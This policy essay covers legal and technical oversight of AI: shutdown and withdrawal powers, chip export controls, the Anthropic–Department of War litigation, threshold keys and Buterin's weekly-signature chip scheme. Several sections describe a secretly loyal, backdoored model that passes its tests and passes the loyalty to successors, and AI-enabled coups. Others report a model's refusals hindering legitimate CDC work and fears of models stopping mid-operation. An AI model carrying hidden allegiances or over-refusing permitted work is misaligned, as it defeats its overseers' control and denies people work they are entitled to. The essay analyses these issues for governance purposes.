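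The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their providers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. The Act doesn't prescribe a shutdown function for these models, but a provider must be able to withdraw a model to comply with a withdrawal request. Before the Commission requests a measure, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider and accept binding commitments instead. The dialogue gives the provider a chance to respond, which Anthropic didn't have in June, but it would also delay action in an emergency.

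Open-weight models with systemic risk are not exempt from these duties. The Commission can therefore act against a company that publishes one, and can ask it to stop distributing the model. But a recall would affect only users who chose to cooperate or whose hosting company removed the model.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has moved further on chips than on models. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether anyone has illegally diverted them to a country such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. On 28 June, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

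Under that version, the Commerce Department would report on possible mechanisms within 210 days of enactment, propose rules within 270 days and make them final within a year. The rules would apply to chips for data centres. A "chip security mechanism" could be a location check that measures signal delay, a periodic inspection, or a statement by a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, so the Act might require no change to the chips themselves. The department could also keep a register of each exported chip's location and current user, which would be a valuable target for thieves.

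The June text doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area), or location checks that need changes to hardware. The rules would not apply to chips in the United States. The department could waive the requirements, after 30 days' notice to Congress, if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met. These limits largely meet the security objection to built-in shutdown, but they mean an overseer would learn that a chip had gone missing and couldn't stop it from working. The department would assess stronger mechanisms within two years of enactment and could require them up to two years after that.

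The revision also changed the basic duty. The March text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires them only to the extent consistent with the department's recommendations, which gives officials more freedom to require little. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that inspections need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move illegal chips beforehand, so visits should be random or at very short notice. The department could still require this in its rules.

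The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version of the bill would cost the government about $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Chip makers and their customers would bear additional costs.

By November the Senate's defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final defence package, according to unnamed people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. They said the chip measures had changed little. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act had a good chance of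 becoming law.

### Code as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but officials told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they required official permission before speaking. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the court never decided the question.

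A different appeals court reached a more lasting decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. But it said judges must also consider what the code does when a computer runs it, and sent the case back to the lower court.

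Model weights fit this reasoning less well than source code does. Nobody can read billions of numbers as an explanation, and most people download them to run the model. But researchers publish weights so that others can check and extend their work, and some researchers study the numbers directly. A court might give weights some protection but still let the government restrict them for what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court took this approach to a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It accepted that code was speech but upheld an order against posting the program.

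The objection is weakest against a shutdown requirement for hosted models, because such a requirement regulates how a company runs a service and doesn't prevent anyone from publishing. A company could still claim that the government was forcing it to write code. Apple made that argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the court never ruled on the argument.

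The account clause in the AI Kill Switch Act is more vulnerable. A company may forbid speech on its service that the government generally can't ban, such as erotica or insults about politicians. If the Secretary could have an account suspended because its owner might break the company's terms, officials could use those terms to silence that speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the government dislikes. Congress could avoid most of this problem by deleting the reference to terms of service.

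### A shutdown before a hearing

The Constitution also requires due process, which usually means notice and a hearing before the government takes someone's property. Courts make exceptions for emergencies. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize and destroy spoiled poultry without first giving the owner a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. An order to stop an AI system that was attacking a power grid would probably qualify too. The June export order is harder to defend as an emergency measure, since the letter didn't describe the danger and Anthropic had to guess what it was.

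The AI Kill Switch Act gives the company more protection than that, but does little for its customers. Only the company can use the bill's appeal procedure. A hospital that relied on the model would receive a notice, if practicable, and a person whose account the Secretary had identified might not learn who had identified it. Non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from public records laws, so outsiders could find it hard to judge whether a shutdown had been justified. A short hearing for affected users afterwards, with an exception for secret evidence, would do little to slow the government in an emergency.

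### Foreign developers and open publication

Governments that want to control who gets a copy of an open-weight model have to intervene before it is published, which is also when the objection to prior restraint is strongest. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a proposal of this kind, the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. Developers of covered models would have to give the National Security Agency access before release. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model.

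That deadline may help the proposal survive in court. When the Supreme Court has allowed officials to review films before their release, it has required a quick decision and prompt access to a judge. A court might still object if the agency could demand any change it liked. The proposal also goes well beyond President Donald Trump's policy. His order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary testing and stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

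None of these American rules would bind a developer that publishes from another country. Chinese companies make several of the leading open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials investigate abroad "consistent with applicable law", but they couldn't send inspectors into a Chinese data centre without China's consent. The United States can act against a foreign company's American business, and the EU can restrict its access to the European market, but a developer that gives its model away may have little business in either place. Another of Gottheimer's bills, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese open-weight models from US government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, but everyone else could still download the models.

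## Who oversees when the operator is a government

Governments regulate AI systems, but they also run them. An official with the power to shut down a company's model is unlikely to use that power against his own department. If a government operates a system unsafely, someone else has to oversee it, such as the designer, a court or a legislature. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested how much a designer can do.

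### Two prohibited uses

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Department was already using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations among the permitted uses. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system chooses and attacks a target without a human decision.

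In autumn 2025 the Department demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The California judge, Rita Lin, later pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security, not as a threat to it.

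Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower and relied on two different laws. Officials then ordered Claude removed from the Department's systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in their work for the Department.

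The Department argued that elected leaders and the commanders under them decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier claims a veto over military operations if its terms are stricter than the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also said that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He cited a December 2025 meeting at which the company's leaders said the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either prohibition. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander under attack could hardly rely on it.

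Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also said that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a contract limited only by the law might permit much of it. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the Department may choose its suppliers and negotiate its terms, and Amodei had offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic objected that the Department was using a law against sabotage to punish the company for its public statements and negotiating position.

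### What Anthropic could still control

The dispute conflated two kinds of power. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain backdoors. The power to intervene in this way would be retained oversight. Anthropic told the appeals court in April that it had no way to manipulate Claude on classified military networks, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*.

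Judge Lin found it undisputed that once the Department had deployed a model, Anthropic could not access it, alter it, shut it down or see what anyone asked it. Claude Gov includes a program that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the program can't block anything. A deployed model also doesn't change by itself. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Department and its cloud suppliers test before approving it. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access.

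Anthropic could therefore no longer see, report or stop what the Department did, much like a developer whose weights anyone can download. The company still had a contract, but it would learn of a breach only if the Department admitted it or somebody leaked it. Its main leverage was that it could decline to supply the next model.

Anthropic also retained some power to refuse, through restrictions it had trained into Claude before delivery. It trains its models not to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and to follow its published constitution. Such restrictions have hindered government work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem.

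A contract can define a prohibited use by its purpose, but a model trained to refuse that use often can't recognise it. For example, a request to find connections among 10,000 telephone records looks much the same whether the telephones belong to foreign soldiers or to people in Ohio, even if the contract prohibits surveillance of one group. The contract also can't make the model refuse. Judge Lin described the usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

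### The appeals court's reading of "manipulate"

One of the two designations was made under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, and challenges to it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. On 25 September 2026, that court ruled two to one for the Department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (No. 26-1049). According to the ruling, the statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. The person's aim must be to surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product's function or use.

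Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile acts by "manipulate", because the word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which needn't imply a bad motive. On that reading, they reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's design by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks, and affects its function because the training prevents users from doing some of what they want. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* summarises the test as what a supplier does to a product's function, not why. The majority accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain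 Risk* (2026).

On this reading, Anthropic could be a risk without access to the Department's networks, because it had done the manipulating before delivery. Its evidence that it had no remote control answered Michael's memo but not the majority's argument.

The majority also relied on a disagreement over a military operation, after an Anthropic executive talking to a software supplier had questioned Claude's use in it. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says that press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to this use. The majority nevertheless thought the episode had left the Department uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed. Reuters' *US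 appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

That concern is partly reasonable, because even a model that never changes can refuse to continue in a situation its testers didn't try. But this is true of other companies' models too, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The contract the Department wanted wouldn't have fixed the problem either, because deleting two prohibitions from a contract doesn't change what the model refuses to do.

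Anthropic's constitutional claims also failed. The majority held that the Department acted because the company refused a contract term the Department considered essential, not because the company supports AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion. In the majority's view, the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

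Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, her dissent concerned whether Anthropic met the statutory definition. The one-line summary there says she found that it did, but a "not" is probably missing. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest that the law was meant for other threats. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic complains that a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" now presumptively covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

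An example supports this complaint. Suppose a company sells the army laptops that lock after ten wrong passwords. The company has deliberately limited how soldiers can use the laptops, so it seems to have manipulated the laptops under the majority's definition. The army is unlikely to ban them, because the Secretary must also find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the definition itself would no longer protect the company. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, makes a similar objection in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

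### A different law in California

A month earlier, on 27 August, Judge Lin had struck down the other designation, which the Department had made under section 3252 of title 10. The two statutes are similarly worded, but the differences mattered.

| | California ruling, section 3252 | Washington ruling, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose acts count | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Acts covered besides sabotage and malicious functions | "Otherwise subvert" | "Extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
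| Do openly declared restrictions count? | No | Yes |
| Did officials retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get fair process? | No | Yes |
| Designation | Struck down | Upheld |

Judge Lin read section 3252 as a law about covert acts and hacking. She wrote that a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms. She also found no evidence that the Department had considered less intrusive measures, such as using its ordinary powers to remove a supplier's products.

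Other evidence made the judge doubt that officials feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the date on the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". The government later discussed working with Anthropic on the company's Mythos model. The judge concluded that the Department had wanted to make a public example of a critic. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's wider order against doing any business with the company. The Department conceded that it had no statutory basis for Hegseth's order.

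The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions, since the law it was applying doesn't require a bad motive. The wording of the statutes differs enough that both readings could be right. The findings about retaliation are harder to reconcile, because both concern why the same officials acted in the same few days. They may differ partly because of what each court was reviewing. Judge Lin's case included the announcements by Trump and Hegseth, which attacked Anthropic in very personal terms.

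On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same judges or by the full appeals court. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that the full court would probably agree to hear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until a court decides otherwise, the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. The September ruling doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the government.

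### Whether a supplier should set the limits

Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls the Department's designation of Anthropic an abuse of power and agrees with both of the company's prohibitions, but argues that elected representatives, rather than a company, should set limits on what an army may do. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, goes further, arguing that a company can decline the government's business but can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

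The veto argument would be very strong against a company that could switch off a weapon from its headquarters. It is weaker against terms that the company disclosed before signing the contract, because a government that dislikes them can buy elsewhere. It becomes stronger if the military comes to depend on a product it can't quickly replace. The six months for removing Claude suggest some dependence, but not so much that the military couldn't function without it.

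The Department could replace Anthropic, so the company's prohibitions may have restrained it very little. Hegseth had told the company that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI agreed to supply the military soon after the Department cancelled Anthropic's contract. A government that wants to do something one supplier forbids need only switch to another. A statute against mass surveillance with AI would bind the government whichever model it used. But it would work only if somebody outside the chain of command could check compliance, which would require records of the system's use that Anthropic never had. Claude Gov already scores requests for risk, so a cleared inspector or a congressional committee could perhaps review the riskiest ones without any company having access to the network.

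### When a few people hold the controls

The Department's fear of hidden control had little support in this case, but it is sensible in general. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power because it would remove the need for other people's cooperation. A general who attempts a coup today needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running, and coups have sometimes failed because such people refused. If AI systems do most of their work, the general may need very few people.

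Davidson and colleagues warn that the head of a government or company could openly insist that its AI systems obey him personally, as a ruler might appoint only loyal officers. They also warn that a few people could have sole access to AI abilities in weapons development, cyberattack or strategy that nobody else could match.

A third danger, the secret loyalty, is the closest to a backdoor. Someone with enough access to a model's training could give it a hidden allegiance. The model would behave normally for its users and pass its tests, but serve whoever it was loyal to when an opportunity arose. If developers use that model to help build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and years later the army might buy a system that obeys someone outside it. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) gives this idea some experimental support. It found that hidden harmful behaviour could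 survive standard safety training, but the researchers had trained the behaviour into the models themselves, and it was much simpler than a lasting political loyalty. *AI-Enabled Coups* likewise offers scenarios rather than examples of coups that AI has made possible.

Openly declared oversight can also help someone take power if few people control it. Suppose all advanced chips need monthly licences and a president controls the licensing office. During a disputed election, he could renew the licences of his party and the security services and let those held by newspapers and the election authority lapse. He wouldn't need to read anyone's data or break into anything. The scheme would be more useful to him the more of the country's computing it covered.

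Davidson and colleagues recommend measures including published rules for how models behave, independent audits for secret loyalties, and sharing access to the strongest abilities among several parties. They also want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, which overlaps with the case for law-following AI. Under the September ruling, however, a company that trains a model to refuse unlawful orders from the head of the armed forces has "manipulated" the model's function, as the majority understands the word. To exclude such a model, a defence secretary planning a coup would have to claim that national security required doing so, and the supplier would have to persuade a court that he was lying.

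### Any three of five

Dividing a control among several parties who must act together can keep any one person from abusing it. Clipper did this with its two escrow agencies, but either could block access by refusing or by losing its share. A threshold scheme is more flexible because it can give shares to five holders and require any three of them to act.

Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. It uses the fact that it takes three points to determine a parabola. If the secret number is 7, the five holders can be given the heights of a parabola that has height 7 at position 0, such as 7 + 2x + x². Its heights at positions 1 to 5 are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. The first three holders can recover the secret by working out 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7, and any other three can use a similar sum. Two holders can't, because parabolas through their two points can have any height at position 0. Real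 schemes use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares reveal nothing about the secret. Newer methods let three holders sign an order jointly without putting the key together, which avoids Clipper's problem that anyone with the rebuilt key could use it again.

Requiring more key holders to agree makes a wrongful shutdown less likely, but it also makes a failure to shut down in an emergency more likely. Suppose a court, a legislative committee, a regulator, the designer and a foreign ally each hold a share of a key that can shut down an AI system. Each has a 10% chance of being corrupt and helping to shut down a system that should keep running. In a real emergency, each also has a 10% chance of being unreachable or refusing to act. If these chances are independent, the risks are as follows.

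| Holders who must agree | Risk that corrupt holders can misuse the key | Risk that a justified shutdown fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five key holders to agree keeps both risks below 1%, compared with 10% each for a single body. But this depends heavily on the holders being independent. If one president can give orders to three of them, and the chance that he is corrupt is also 10%, the risk of misuse rises from 0.9% to 10%, even if the other two are honest. Five keys in one government may therefore be little better than one, and the choice of holders matters more than the cryptography.

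If the holders of a shutdown key can't agree to use it, the system keeps running, which is bad if it is attacking a power grid. A licence that the holders must renew carries the opposite risk, because deadlock stops the system even if it runs a hospital. However many holders must agree, the designer has to decide which failure would do less harm, and the answer may differ between a weapon and a medical service.

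### Weekly signatures for AI chips

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a worldwide version of joint renewal in his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*. He wanted a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if advanced AI seemed about to cause a catastrophe. He preferred to start with legal liability for harm and add hardware controls only if liability proved insufficient.

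Under his proposal, manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware, but not consumer devices, with a trusted chip. The hardware would keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them not linked to any military. The signatures would be the same for every device, so the bodies could not authorise one machine without authorising all the others.

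This last feature would stop the president in the licensing example from renewing his supporters' licences while letting the newspapers' lapse, because one permission would cover everyone. It also makes the scheme useless against a single unsafe operator, since nobody would halt every large AI system in the world to stop one fraudster, or even one army. Buterin designed it for a general emergency, and it would have to exist alongside controls on individual misuse.

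Requiring all three signatures strongly protects against improper permission, but it also lets any one body stop everything. Suppose each body fails to sign on time in one week out of a thousand, because of a strike, a cyberattack or a quarrel. The chance of at least one worldwide stoppage in a year would then be about 14%. A grace period of a few weeks would prevent most accidental stoppages, but would also delay a deliberate one.

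A government could also pressure one of the bodies to withhold its signature as a threat. It would normally have little to gain, because its own hardware would stop too. But a government with a large stock of older chips that need no signature, or with engineers who have learned to defeat the check, could halt its rivals' computing while its own continued.
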